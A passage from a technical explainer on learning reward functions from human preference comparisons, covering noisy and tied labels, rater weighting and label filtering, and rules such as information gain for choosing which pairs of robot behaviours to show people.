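Judging by regret requires the rater to recognise good play, which is harder for someone new to the task. Learning from regret requires the algorithm to estimate the best achievable return under every reward function it considers, which is easy on a grid of 100 squares and much harder for a robot arm. Raters who judge by regret can still help an algorithm based on partial return, as may have happened in Enduro, where the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

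### Allowing for slips and ties

Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the predicted error rate is 5 per cent even on the easiest pair. Their model replaces P, the probability from the Bradley–Terry formula, with 0.9P + 0.05.

This weakens the push that a surprising label gives the predicted returns. If the rater chooses a clip whose predicted return is 1 point lower than the other clip's, the push falls from 0.73 to 0.61. At a gap of 3 points it falls from 0.95 to 0.44, and at 6 points from almost 1 to 0.04. In effect, an answer that strongly contradicts the predictions counts as a slip, even when the answer is right and the predictions are badly wrong.

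An "equal" button removes a different source of noise, the guesses raters have to make when they see no difference. Over many such pairs, guesses bring the two predicted returns closer together, just as ties do, but any single guess may push them apart. A "cannot compare" button is for pairs where the rater doesn't understand what is happening. Dropping these pairs is better than labeling them equal, because an "equal" label would train the reward model on a judgment nobody made.

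*Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) lets the rater give any number from 0 to 1, so that a slight preference can count less than a strong one. Agents trained on these graded answers collected more reward in simulated robot tasks. However, a program calculated the grades from the true reward, and it based them on how good the winning clip was, not on how much better it was than the other clip. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that people can grade their preferences consistently.

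### When does a vote help?

Suppose five raters judge the same pair, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The vote raises accuracy from 70 to about 84 per cent. With eleven raters it would be about 92 per cent.

The calculation fails if the raters share a misconception. Suppose the camera angle is misleading in 30 per cent of pairs, and everyone judges those pairs wrongly and the rest correctly. Each rater is right 70 per cent of the time, but all five always give the same answer, so the majority is also right 70 per cent of the time, and adding more raters who make the same mistake would not help.

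Real cases probably lie in between. If two thirds of pairs are clear, with each rater right 90 per cent of the time, and one third are misleading, with each rater right only 30 per cent of the time, the average is again 70 per cent. A majority vote of five raters raises accuracy to 99 per cent on the clear pairs but lowers it to 16 per cent on the misleading ones, so overall accuracy is 72 per cent. Nearly all the remaining errors are on the misleading pairs, where most raters make the same mistake.

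Majority voting also uses five answers to produce one label. An answer that is right 70 per cent of the time carries about 0.12 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a label that is certain to be right. Five such answers on different pairs carry 0.59 bits in total, while the majority label from five answers on one pair is right 84 per cent of the time and carries 0.36 bits. If the reward model can handle noisy labels, it should learn more from new pairs than from repeated votes. Voting makes more sense when there are few pairs to judge, as in the Mechanical Turk test of T-REX.

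### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates each rater's reliability without an answer key, using a method from earlier work on combining predictions. The method assumes that raters make errors independently, in which case two raters agree more often than chance only because both tend to be right. A rater who often agrees with the others is therefore probably reliable.

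Three raters might, for example, be right 90, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. Each answer counts as +1 for the first clip or −1 for the second. A rater's margin is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the margins here are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. If each clip is the better one equally often, the covariance between two raters is the product of their margins. This gives 0.32 for the first and second raters, 0.16 for the first and third, and 0.08 for the second and third. Only one set of margins fits all three covariances (apart from reversing every sign), so the algorithm can calculate the margins from the covariances and use them as weights. The best rater then outweighs the other two together, and the weighted vote is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a simple majority.

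With real data, the estimates are less exact. Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most of whom were wrong on 15 to 40 per cent of pairs. Weighting was more accurate than the majority vote in about 90 per cent of the crowds, mostly by no more than four percentage points. It helped most when the raters differed widely in reliability. In a crowd where weighting gained about four points, agents trained on the weighted labels also performed better on three simulated robots. The difference in the agents' performance was smaller in a crowd where the two methods were about equally accurate.

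The method needs every rater to judge every pair, which is expensive, and it was not tested on people. It also assumes that most raters have the right goal in mind. If most raters share a misconception, the few who don't will look unreliable.

A minority with a different goal also looks unreliable. In one simulation, 11 raters wanted a one-legged robot to run fast and four wanted it to jump high. The raters who wanted running mostly had positive weights, and those who wanted jumping mostly had negative ones. A negative weight reverses a vote, so the minority's answers counted in favour of the clips they had rejected. But the weights also show that a second group exists. In a crowd of 150, an automatic procedure used them to separate the two groups fairly reliably, and the researchers could then produce labels for each group with almost no errors. This worked only while running and jumping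 were in conflict. Once the robot could do both, the two groups gave the same answers and could no longer be separated.

### Filtering suspect labels

Another approach is to look for labels that don't fit what the reward model has learned from the rest. Neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a wrong label tends to have a large loss early in training. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this tendency to sort labels each time the reward model trains.

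If the loss on correct labels never exceeds 0.3, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least 0.74 and the wrong one at most 0.26. A wrong label therefore has a loss of at least 1.35, and any label above that threshold is suspect. RIME estimates the threshold from the largest loss among the labels it accepted in the previous update. It adds a margin because the agent keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour on which the reward model may itself be wrong. The margin is wide at first and narrows later. RIME trains on the labels below the threshold. If the model gives a label a probability of less than 1 in 1,000, RIME reverses it, on the assumption that the rater chose the wrong clip. It ignores the labels in between for that round.

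Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with a program that answered according to the true reward, then reversed a fixed share of its answers at random. Walker and Quadruped are simulated walking robots, scored by return, and Button press is a robot-arm task, scored by success rate. The last column shows PEBBLE, the algorithm that RIME builds on.

| Task and number of labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the labels | Same labels, PEBBLE |
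|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 | 431 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 | 125 |
| Button press, 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% | 22.0% |

The filter helps a great deal but doesn't make up for all the errors. RIME did worse with 30 per cent of its labels wrong than with 20 per cent wrong, even though it had twice as many labels at the higher error rate. Random reversals also suit this method because they form no pattern for the reward model to learn. If raters share a misconception, the reward model can learn it, and the filter will then throw out or reverse correct labels.

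The researchers also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated robot to do backflips by giving 100 labels. The students knew the goal but had no other guidance. Nearly 40 per cent of their labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task, yet the agent trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the errors had been random, 100 labels of that quality would have carried less than the 3 bits of information needed to pick one of eight reward functions. Many of the "errors" therefore probably fell on pairs that were close in quality, or reflected the students' own reasonable views of what makes a good backflip.

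### How many wrong labels are too many?

Published results differ widely on how many wrong labels reward learning can tolerate. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark study in which performance suffered badly when just 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. T-REX tolerated about 15 per cent in a test on Hopper, and in the Mechanical Turk test it beat the best demonstration of Beam Rider with 37 per cent of the labels wrong.

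Much of the difference probably comes from which pairs were wrong. The Hopper ranking contained nine trajectories, which form 36 pairs, and Brown and colleagues added noise by swapping only neighbours. At 15 per cent noise, which T-REX tolerated, about five pairs were wrong. The worst trajectory can overtake the best only if at least eight pairs (22 per cent) are wrong, because each of the seven trajectories between them must also change places with one or the other. The best and worst were therefore always in the right order, and most mistakes were between trajectories of similar rank. In the 2021 benchmark, the program reversed labels with the same probability however different the two clips were, so an obvious failure could be labelled better than a near-perfect run.

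The standard for the Beam Rider result was also easier to meet. The result is the best of three training runs, whereas each Hopper figure is an average of nine, and the agent only had to beat playthroughs by partly trained agents. Checking the labels on a sample of pairs with a large, obvious difference would reveal more about a set of labels than its overall error rate does.

### Can training make raters more predictable?

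If people don't answer as an algorithm expects, researchers can change the algorithm, as Knox and colleagues did, or try to change the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in a similar delivery game. They showed some people each clip's partial return or regret. They taught others to calculate one of these quantities and had them practise using it. For a third group, they changed only the question.

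| Change | Target | People in the group | Answers closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown on screen | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
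| | Regret | 9 | No clear change | Yes |

Showing raters the numbers worked best, but it requires knowing the reward function that the labels are used to learn. Training raters is more practical but did not always help. People trained to judge by partial return did so, but their labels produced a worse reward model than those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the labels fitting several reward functions equally well. People trained to calculate regret in one game did not do so in another game with different rewards. They also reported more trouble concentrating than the partial-return group, so the calculation was probably too tiring. Most groups were small, and the researchers judged the last column from performance curves without a statistical test.

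Changing the question takes almost no effort, but the effects were small and sometimes unexpected. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path ended up. This wording shifted their answers significantly towards regret, which was not the target.

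One objection is that these interventions change the preferences they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions leave people's goals alone and change only how people turn those goals into answers. That fairly describes the experiment, because participants had learned the value of every event in the game beforehand and every group had the same goal. Outside an experiment, the rater may be the only authority on what counts as good. A rater asked to judge "immediate outcomes" may ignore a danger just after the clip ends, even though they care about it.

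Ordinary instructions raise the same difficulty. Yuan and colleagues told crowd workers what to value when they asked them to put avoiding collisions above speed. Teaching raters to judge decisions instead of luck leaves them more choice about what to value, and it seems to go less against their habits. In the second game, regret fitted the answers of untrained people better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained in it.

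## How does a robot choose which two behaviours to show?

A robot can choose its questions by keeping track of which reward functions still fit the person's answers and looking for two behaviours that those functions rank differently. With the best pair, every plausible reward function predicts a confident answer, but half favour one behaviour and half favour the other. The robot may also be unsure of the answer because the two behaviours are equally good, in which case asking teaches it nothing. Selection rules differ mainly in whether they can distinguish these two reasons for uncertainty.

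### The query loop

Active query selection repeats four steps. The program keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every reward function it considers possible. It scores candidate pairs by how much an answer is likely to teach it, shows the person the pair with the highest score, and uses the answer to update the belief. Bayes' rule gives the update after an answer q to a query Q:

new belief(w) ∝ P(q | Q, w) × old belief(w).

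Here P is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person with feature weights w gives that answer.

Suppose a car considers only two reward functions, one favouring speed and one favouring distance from other cars, and gives each a starting probability of 0.5. It shows a person a fast drive close to other cars and a slower drive with more room. The person has a 90 per cent chance of picking the fast drive if the speed reward is correct, and a 10 per cent chance if the distance reward is correct. If the person picks the fast drive, the probability of the speed reward rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. Picking the faster drive again in a second question with the same chances would raise it to almost 0.99.

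With real features, infinitely many weights are possible. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) starts with a uniform belief over all weight vectors of length 1 or less, and represents the belief by a random sample that contains more weights from the likelier regions.

The program plans only one question ahead. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) that finding the best sequence of questions, each depending on the earlier answers, is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

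### Recorded clips or new trajectories

The simplest source of candidates is behaviour the robot has already recorded. Christiano and colleagues drew clips from what the agent had just done in training. Bıyık and colleagues, in their simulated experiments, generated 500,000 random pairs in advance, stored the features of every trajectory, and searched the whole list before each question. This search always finds the best pair on the list, but the list may not contain a good one. Random driving, for example, rarely produces two skilled manoeuvres that are hard to choose between.

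The alternative is query synthesis, in which the program creates the two trajectories itself. Sadigh and colleagues did this for a simulated car, with a program that searches over the starting positions, the actions of another car, and two sequences of actions for the car whose reward it is learning. The starting positions and the other car's actions are the same in both trajectories, so the person compares only the two ways of responding. The score changes smoothly with all these quantities, so the program can improve a pair in small steps, much as one trains a neural network.

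Synthesis can produce situations that hardly ever occur in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes. But it needs a simulator or an accurate model of how the robot moves, and the search can stop at a pair that is merely better than its neighbours. It can also produce trajectories that no sensible driver would choose. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) avoids this by first choosing two weight lists, w₁ and w₂, that are both likely but far apart. It picks the two that maximise

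p(w₁) p(w₂) + μ × distance(w₁, w₂),

where μ sets how much the distance counts. Each trajectory shown is then the best one for its own weights, so both look purposeful.

### Ensemble disagreement

Christiano and colleagues train three copies of their reward model on different random selections of the labels. Each copy predicts the probability that the person prefers clip A. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the predictions and P̄ is their average, the score of the pair is the variance

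[(P₁ − P̄)² + (P₂ − P̄)² + (P₃ − P̄)²] / 3.

The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those with the highest variance across the three networks' predictions. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a variance of 0.107, while 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 give only 0.007. If all three networks predict a tie (0.5), the variance is zero and the pair ranks last.

The three networks are a very small sample of the reward functions that fit the labels, and they may all make the same mistake. If no label has covered spilled water, all three may leave it out of their reward estimates and make the same confident prediction about two clips in which only one robot spills. Christiano and colleagues call the method a "crude approximation" and would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer. On some tasks, the method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

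### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues' rule measures how much volume each answer would remove from the space of possible weights. The program multiplies the probability of each weight list by the probability of the answer if those weights were correct, and doesn't rescale the results to add up to 1. The volume removed is the amount by which their total falls short of 1.

When the person picks A, the program loses the average of 1 − P(A | w) over its sample of weights. The rule chooses the pair that maximises the smaller of the two possible losses:

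min { average of 1 − P(A | w), average of 1 − P(B | w) }.

The robot scores each pair by the smaller of the two averages, so a high score guarantees a large cut in the possible reward functions whichever answer the person gives. The two averages always add up to 1, so the highest possible score is 0.5, for a pair on which the robot considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues instead use the expected loss, 2P̄(1 − P̄) for a pair with average prediction P̄, which ranks pairs in the same order.

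To make sampling faster, Sadigh replaces the logistic curve in the update with a simpler function. Let φ be the features of A minus those of B, and let I be +1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B. The program multiplies the belief in w by

min(1, exp(I w · φ)).

Weights that score the chosen trajectory at least as high as the rejected one keep their full value. Those that score the rejected trajectory 1 point higher keep 37 per cent, and those that score it 3 points higher keep 5 per cent. This function is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. The product of log-concave functions is also log-concave, so the belief never splits into separate peaks, no matter how many answers are added. A random walk can therefore sample it efficiently without getting stuck on one of several peaks. The walk can always start from w = 0, where every factor has its maximum value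 of 1.

Sadigh also proves that the one-step-ahead rule removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, given ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For ε = 0.05, ln 20 is about 3, so 30 questions chosen by the rule remove at least 95 per cent of the volume that the best strategy removes with 10. The proof assumes the logistic model of the person's answers and leaves out errors from sampling and imperfect search. It also compares the rule only with strategies that choose from the same feasible pairs. If none of those pairs is informative, the bound still holds but the robot learns little.

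A larger problem is that the volume removed doesn't measure learning. If the program shows the same trajectory twice, the logistic formula gives either answer a probability of 0.5 under every weight list, so any answer halves the total belief. Ten such questions would remove 99.9 per cent of the volume, but the relative probabilities of the weights would not change and the person's time would be wasted. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories is among the best queries under this rule. Sadigh's simpler function would score the same pair at zero, because φ is zero and the volume doesn't shrink, so the flaw appears only when the program scores pairs with the logistic formula.

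### Information gain

The insight behind the next rule, as *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) put it, is that a robot which naively minimises its own uncertainty may ask questions that are very hard to answer. The remedy is to subtract the uncertainty that a person would still have even if the robot knew their preferences exactly. For a probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

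which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The score of a pair is then

information gain = H(P̄) − average of H(P(A | w)).

H(P̄) is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The average that follows it is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer if the person's weights were known. The table applies this rule, volume removal (in its expected form) and ensemble disagreement to four pairs.

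| Predicted chance that the person picks A | Variance | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% under every hypothesis (identical trajectories) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 90% under half the hypotheses, 10% under the other half | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| 90% under half, 50% under the other half | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.15 bits |
| 90% under every hypothesis | 0 | 0.18 | 0 bits |

For the identical trajectories, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so subtracting them gives zero. In the second row, the robot is again 1 bit uncertain about the answer, but it would be only H(0.9) = 0.47 bits uncertain if it knew the person's weights, which leaves 0.53 bits. This matches the car example, where the answer moved the belief from 50/50 to 90/10 and so reduced the car's uncertainty about the reward from 1 bit to 0.47. Volume removal scores these two pairs equally, and it ranks the identical trajectories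 above the third pair, although the robot would learn something only from the third.

P̄(1 − P̄) equals the variance of the predictions plus the average of P(1 − P), which measures how unpredictable the person's answers are. Volume removal includes this second term, so it gives higher scores to questions that the person would answer at random. Ensemble disagreement omits the term and avoids this mistake, although it is cruder in other respects.

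Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that has to learn how fast to merge. In the car's model, every speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally likely to be the person's favourite. The answer to "24.9 or 25.1 mph?" would split that range exactly in half. Another robot could answer the question, but a person would feel no difference between the two speeds.

If a merge loses 1 point of reward for every mph it differs from the person's favourite speed, the two options in "24.9 or 25.1?" never differ by more than 0.2 points. Even a person with a clear favourite picks the better option only 55 per cent of the time, so the answer provides about 0.007 bits of information. "22.5 or 27.5?" also splits the range at 25 mph, because anyone whose favourite is below 25 should choose the slower merge. But most people clearly prefer one of these two options, so the answer provides about 0.74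 bits, a hundred times as much. Volume removal gives both questions the same score, 0.5.

Information gain thus favours easy questions without a separate rule for ease, and scoring a pair takes about as much computing as it does with volume removal. But the calculation measures ease only by how far apart the two returns are. If the return depends mostly on force, which the video doesn't show, the program may predict a confident answer where the person has to guess. The theoretical bound for volume removal also doesn't apply, because its proof relies on a mathematical property that information gain lacks.

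Volume removal and information gain both aim to reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters, as *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) notes. Some of that uncertainty may not matter. If crash penalties of 100 and 200 lead to the same driving, a question that separates them has no practical value. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library of these methods, includes two rules for people who want the best trajectory and don't need the whole reward function. One chooses pairs according to regret, which is roughly how much the robot would lose by acting on one set of weights if the other were right. The other rule, Thompson sampling, aims to keep regret low during the questioning.

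### Changing the scene as well

The surroundings limit what a pair of behaviours can reveal about a person's preferences. If every route to a customer's house is paved, no comparison of routes will show whether the customer minds a delivery robot crossing the grass. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore let the program redesign the scene before it asks for a preference. It changes the surface of some streets in their delivery task, and moves the laptop, fruit and other objects in a task where a robot arm carries coffee across a table.

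For a given scene, the program draws many weight lists from the belief and keeps a few that point in very different directions. For each one, it plans the trajectory that would be best if those were the person's true weights. It then calculates the information gain of every pair of trajectories and uses the highest value as the scene's score.

An outer search then looks for a better scene. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each untested scene's score and how uncertain that prediction is. The program adds a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted score, tries the scene with the highest total, updates the model and repeats. At the end, it shows the person the best pair from the best scene.

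Sadigh and colleagues also varied the scene, by choosing starting positions and another car's actions. They improved one pair of trajectories step by step, whereas Tung and colleagues compare trajectories that are each optimal for a different reward the person might have in mind. This takes a lot of computing time. With ten weight lists and 20 scenes, a single question would require 200 rounds of planning and 900 pair scores, and in some tasks a round of planning means training a policy. The method also assumes that the list of features is complete. If noise is not on the list, a customer who objects to it would answer the questions about grass and gravel without revealing the objection.

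### "About equal" answers

Bıyık and colleagues' version of the "equal" button, labelled "About Equal", comes with a parameter δ for the smallest difference the person notices. The probabilities become

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B),

and P(B) follows by exchanging A and B in the formula for P(A). At δ = 0 the extra option disappears and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model remains. At δ = 1, a person comparing two equal returns says "about equal" 46 per cent of the time and picks each trajectory 27 per cent of the time. If A is 3 points better, they pick it 88 per cent of the time, say "about equal" 10 per cent of the time and pick B in the remaining 2 per cent.

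Christiano and colleagues' treatment of ties has no threshold like δ. With δ in the model, an answer of "about equal" gives the program definite information about how close the two returns are, and the program can calculate in advance how much it would learn from that answer. People differ in how small a difference they notice, and Bıyık and colleagues also describe a version that treats δ as unknown and different for each user.

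The "about equal" option partly fixes volume removal. With three possible answers, the ideal pair makes each equally likely and scores 0.67. A pair of identical trajectories scores 0.64 at δ = 1, so it no longer ranks first, but its score is still far too high. Its information gain remains zero because the chance of an "about equal" answer is the same whatever the weights are.

### When to stop asking

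As the belief narrows, even the best remaining question teaches the robot less. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost c(Q), such as the time it takes to answer, and choose the pair that maximises

information gain − c(Q).

They prove that a robot using information gain should stop, in expectation, exactly when the best available value is negative. If every question costs 0.1 bits and the best remaining pair is expected to yield 0.08 bits, its value is −0.02 and the robot stops. Pairs with long videos, or pairs much like earlier ones, can be given a higher cost, so the robot shows them only if they are correspondingly more informative.

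The stopping rule requires someone to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of a person's time, and no calculation can settle that. It also depends on finding the best pair of behaviours. If the search is poor, the robot may find only questions that don't justify the person's time and stop too early. The robot can also become confident in a wrong belief, because the calculation assumes that the features and the model of the person are correct. A low expected gain means that further questions would hardly change the belief, even if it is wrong.

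### Asking in batches

A robot can take longer to choose a question than a person takes to answer it. When Bıyık and colleagues tried query synthesis with a real robot arm, each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait. Bıyık and Sadigh reduce the waiting by generating several questions at once. But because the robot chooses the whole batch before it gets any of the answers, it needs more questions in total.

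Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs gives ten nearly identical questions, and the first answer makes most of the others redundant. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore start with a larger set of high-scoring pairs and pick a varied batch from it. One method groups the set into as many clusters as there are questions in the batch and takes the most central pair from each. A refinement clusters only the pairs on the outer edge of the set, which differ more from one another. Another method, successive elimination, finds the two most similar pairs, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until the right number remain. According to *APReL*, successive elimination often uses labels most efficiently of these methods.

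*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) treats variety more formally, using a probability distribution over sets that favours those whose members have high scores and little similarity to each other. If two questions have equal scores and a similarity of s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the pair's weight is proportional to 1 − s², which is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.96 for 0.2. The program looks for the batch with the highest weight.

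The batch method also has a bound, but a weak one. With k questions per batch, it is guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks k ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For batches of ten and ε = 0.05, that is 30 times as many, compared with three times for single questions. The proof counts only the first question of each batch, the one expected to remove the most volume, so the result would be this bad only if the other nine were useless. Like the bound for single questions, this one also relies on volume, which is a flawed measure. The later *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) chooses queries by information gain instead.

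### When the reward is a deep network

A belief over five feature weights is easy to sample, but a neural network may have millions of weights, and many very different settings of them predict the same answers. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that so many parameters make active selection either impractical or pointless.

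They suggest a Gaussian process as a compromise. In their example, a robot plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets of different value, and the features are the speed and angle of the shot. A weighted sum of speed and angle can't describe a reward with a peak at each target. A Gaussian process can, because it assumes only that similar shots earn similar rewards. It also estimates how uncertain each reward is and how the uncertainties of two shots are related, which the program needs to calculate information gain. This works with a short list of features, which a reward model that takes in video frames doesn't have.

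Deep reward models therefore mostly rely on ensembles or on the uncertainty of the predicted answer. According to Tung and colleagues, PEBBLE, the algorithm that RIME builds on, can choose pairs by the entropy of that prediction. This is H(P̄) with nothing subtracted, so two equally good clips get the highest possible score, as they do under volume removal.

Another difficulty is that the agent's behaviour keeps changing during training. A clip from an hour ago may be highly uncertain but still useless if it shows states the agent no longer visits. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, QPA, that deals with this by drawing its pairs from the agent's recent experience.

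Ni and colleagues' own rule ignores the reward model's uncertainty altogether and looks for pairs that should be easy to tell apart. They point out that a clip in which the robot arm barely moves can score high on uncertainty, though it says little about the task and invites wrong labels. Their program draws random pairs of recorded clips and measures how densely the gripper's positions cluster in each one. If D(A) and D(B) are the total densities, it keeps the pairs with the highest values of

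1 / (D(A) + D(B)),

which are those with the most movement. It then finds the main line of motion in each clip and, among the remaining pairs, chooses those whose lines are least alike. A person might see one gripper moving towards a door handle and another moving upwards.

This rule is closer than information gain to what a rater sees, since it measures movement on the screen instead of a predicted gap in reward. But it ignores what the reward model can already predict, so it can keep selecting pairs that compare reaching for the handle with moving away from it. The line of motion also has no inherent direction, so the same line fits a gripper moving left and one moving right, and the calculation can treat them as alike or as opposites depending on an arbitrary choice of sign. In the simulated experiments, a synthetic oracle answered every query and no pair was harder for it than another,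 so those results can't show whether the selected pairs are easier for people.

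## Does choosing the questions save human effort?

In simulations, choosing the questions usually reduces the number of answers a robot needs, sometimes by more than half. But it has done worse than picking questions at random on some tasks with neural-network reward models and in one study where the reward had many dimensions. People find questions from some selection rules easier than those from others. Nobody in the main user studies was given randomly chosen questions, however, so these studies can't show how much effort selection saves.

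### Driving lessons from a synthetic oracle

Sadigh and colleagues found that a simulated car learned a driving reward faster when it generated its own questions. As Sadigh describes the experiment, the car had to learn five weights, for staying on the road, keeping to its lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. A synthetic oracle answered every question using the true weights. After each answer, the researchers measured how closely the direction of the car's estimated weights matched that of the true ones, on a scale that starts at 0 and reaches 1 for a perfect match.

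One baseline drew two lists of weights at random from the current belief and showed the best drive for each. This is harder to beat than random driving, because both drives make sense and the pairs improve as the belief narrows. Another baseline chose the best pair from a ready-made sample. Active synthesis did significantly better than both in paired tests (t = 122 against the first and t = 35 against the second). These t-values indicate a consistent advantage but don't measure how many questions it saved. They may also overstate the certainty, because many of the 2,000 paired measurements in each test probably came from the same runs.

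In another test, the program could ask about any difference in features, even one that no real drive would produce. Choosing questions actively still helped, but synthesizing them no longer beat picking them from a ready-made sample. A sample can cover a space of five feature differences quite well, but the space of possible drives is far too large to cover that way. Synthesis therefore seems most useful when good questions are rare among recorded behaviour.

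Sadigh also had people answer ten questions each and then rate the resulting driving on a seven-point scale against driving from slightly and heavily altered weights. They tended to prefer the learned weights. But most people ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributes to the limited features and simulator. The car also started from a reference belief instead of a blank one, which may have added to the similarity. Everyone got actively chosen questions, so the study shows that people can use the method but not that it saves them work.

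### How hard people found the questions

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching around an obstacle with a Fetch robot arm. They ran each comparison 100 times with random true rewards. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "about equal". The simulated users made more mistakes when two trajectories were close in reward, and they gave fewer wrong answers to information-gain questions, especially early on.

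The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a task with a physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule on a task, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one.

| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing, rated from 1 to 7 | Information gain easier | Information gain easier | Information gain easier |
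| Pairs that people could not tell apart | Significantly fewer with information gain | Significantly fewer with information gain | No significant difference reported |
| Behaviour produced by the learned reward | People preferred information gain | People preferred information gain | Not compared |

This is good evidence that the selection rule affects how hard the questions are. It is weaker evidence for selection in general, because volume removal gives its highest score to pairs of identical trajectories. That flaw may well make its questions harder than randomly chosen ones, since two random trajectories often differ visibly. The participants had also ranked the features beforehand to make their preferences more consistent. People who haven't decided what they want might find both kinds of question harder.

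Bıyık and colleagues cite later research which found that information-gain questions, though easy to answer, can mislead people into thinking the robot hasn't learned something it has. The robot asks mostly about what it still doesn't know, so people see little evidence of what it has learned.

### Why selection can do worse than chance

Christiano and colleagues compared their selection rule, which picks the pairs on which three reward models disagree most, with random selection. A synthetic oracle answered every query. On some tasks, agents did better with random pairs. Chance may explain some of this, because each task had only three to five runs. The oracle made no mistakes, so any real harm came from the choice of pairs rather than from wrong answers.

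One likely cause is that three networks give a poor estimate of uncertainty. Suppose the uncertainty is the same for every pair and the networks' predictions follow a bell curve. The variance of three predictions would still differ widely from pair to pair by chance. The program keeps the tenth of its candidates with the highest variance, and these would average 3.3 times the variance of all candidates, even though selecting them would be no better than choosing at random.

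Choosing questions by disagreement would work worse if the networks disagreed most about strange clips, such as a robot flailing on its back. The agent may soon stop behaving that way, and labels on such clips do little to improve the reward model's scores for ordinary movements. The program also assesses each pair of clips separately, so it can waste labels on pairs that are nearly identical.

Pairs whose outcome the reward model can't predict are also often close in quality, and people answer close pairs less reliably. Suppose half of all random pairs would give the model no information, and people answer the other half correctly 90 per cent of the time. A random question then yields 0.27 bits of information on average. Now suppose a selection rule picks only the closest pairs from the useful half, and people answer these correctly 65 per cent of the time. Each question then yields 0.07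 bits, about a quarter as much. In this example, selected questions yield more information than random ones only if people answer at least 79 per cent of the selected pairs correctly.

How much of this an experiment detects depends on how its simulated raters make mistakes. B-Pref (2021), the benchmark in which performance suffered badly when 10 per cent of labels were wrong, compares selection rules using programs that imitate imperfect teachers. Its wrong labels are equally common on easy and close pairs, so a rule that seeks out close pairs doesn't get more wrong labels, although it would with people. Bıyık and colleagues' simulated users are more realistic because they follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which errors are more common on close pairs.

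Even that model assumes that people want what the true reward measures, but the five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* did not always want that. A selection rule tuned on an oracle would treat their disagreements with the true reward as noise.

Some benchmarks can hardly show a benefit from choosing the questions. In many tasks where an agent learns from recorded behaviour, even a trivial reward function produces a good policy, so better questions can do little to improve the score.

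### When to ask

Choosing which pair to show is separate from choosing when to show it. Bad timing caused the endless Pong rallies described earlier, in which Christiano and colleagues' agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score. Those agents received about as many labels as agents that got them throughout training, but they received them all at the start.

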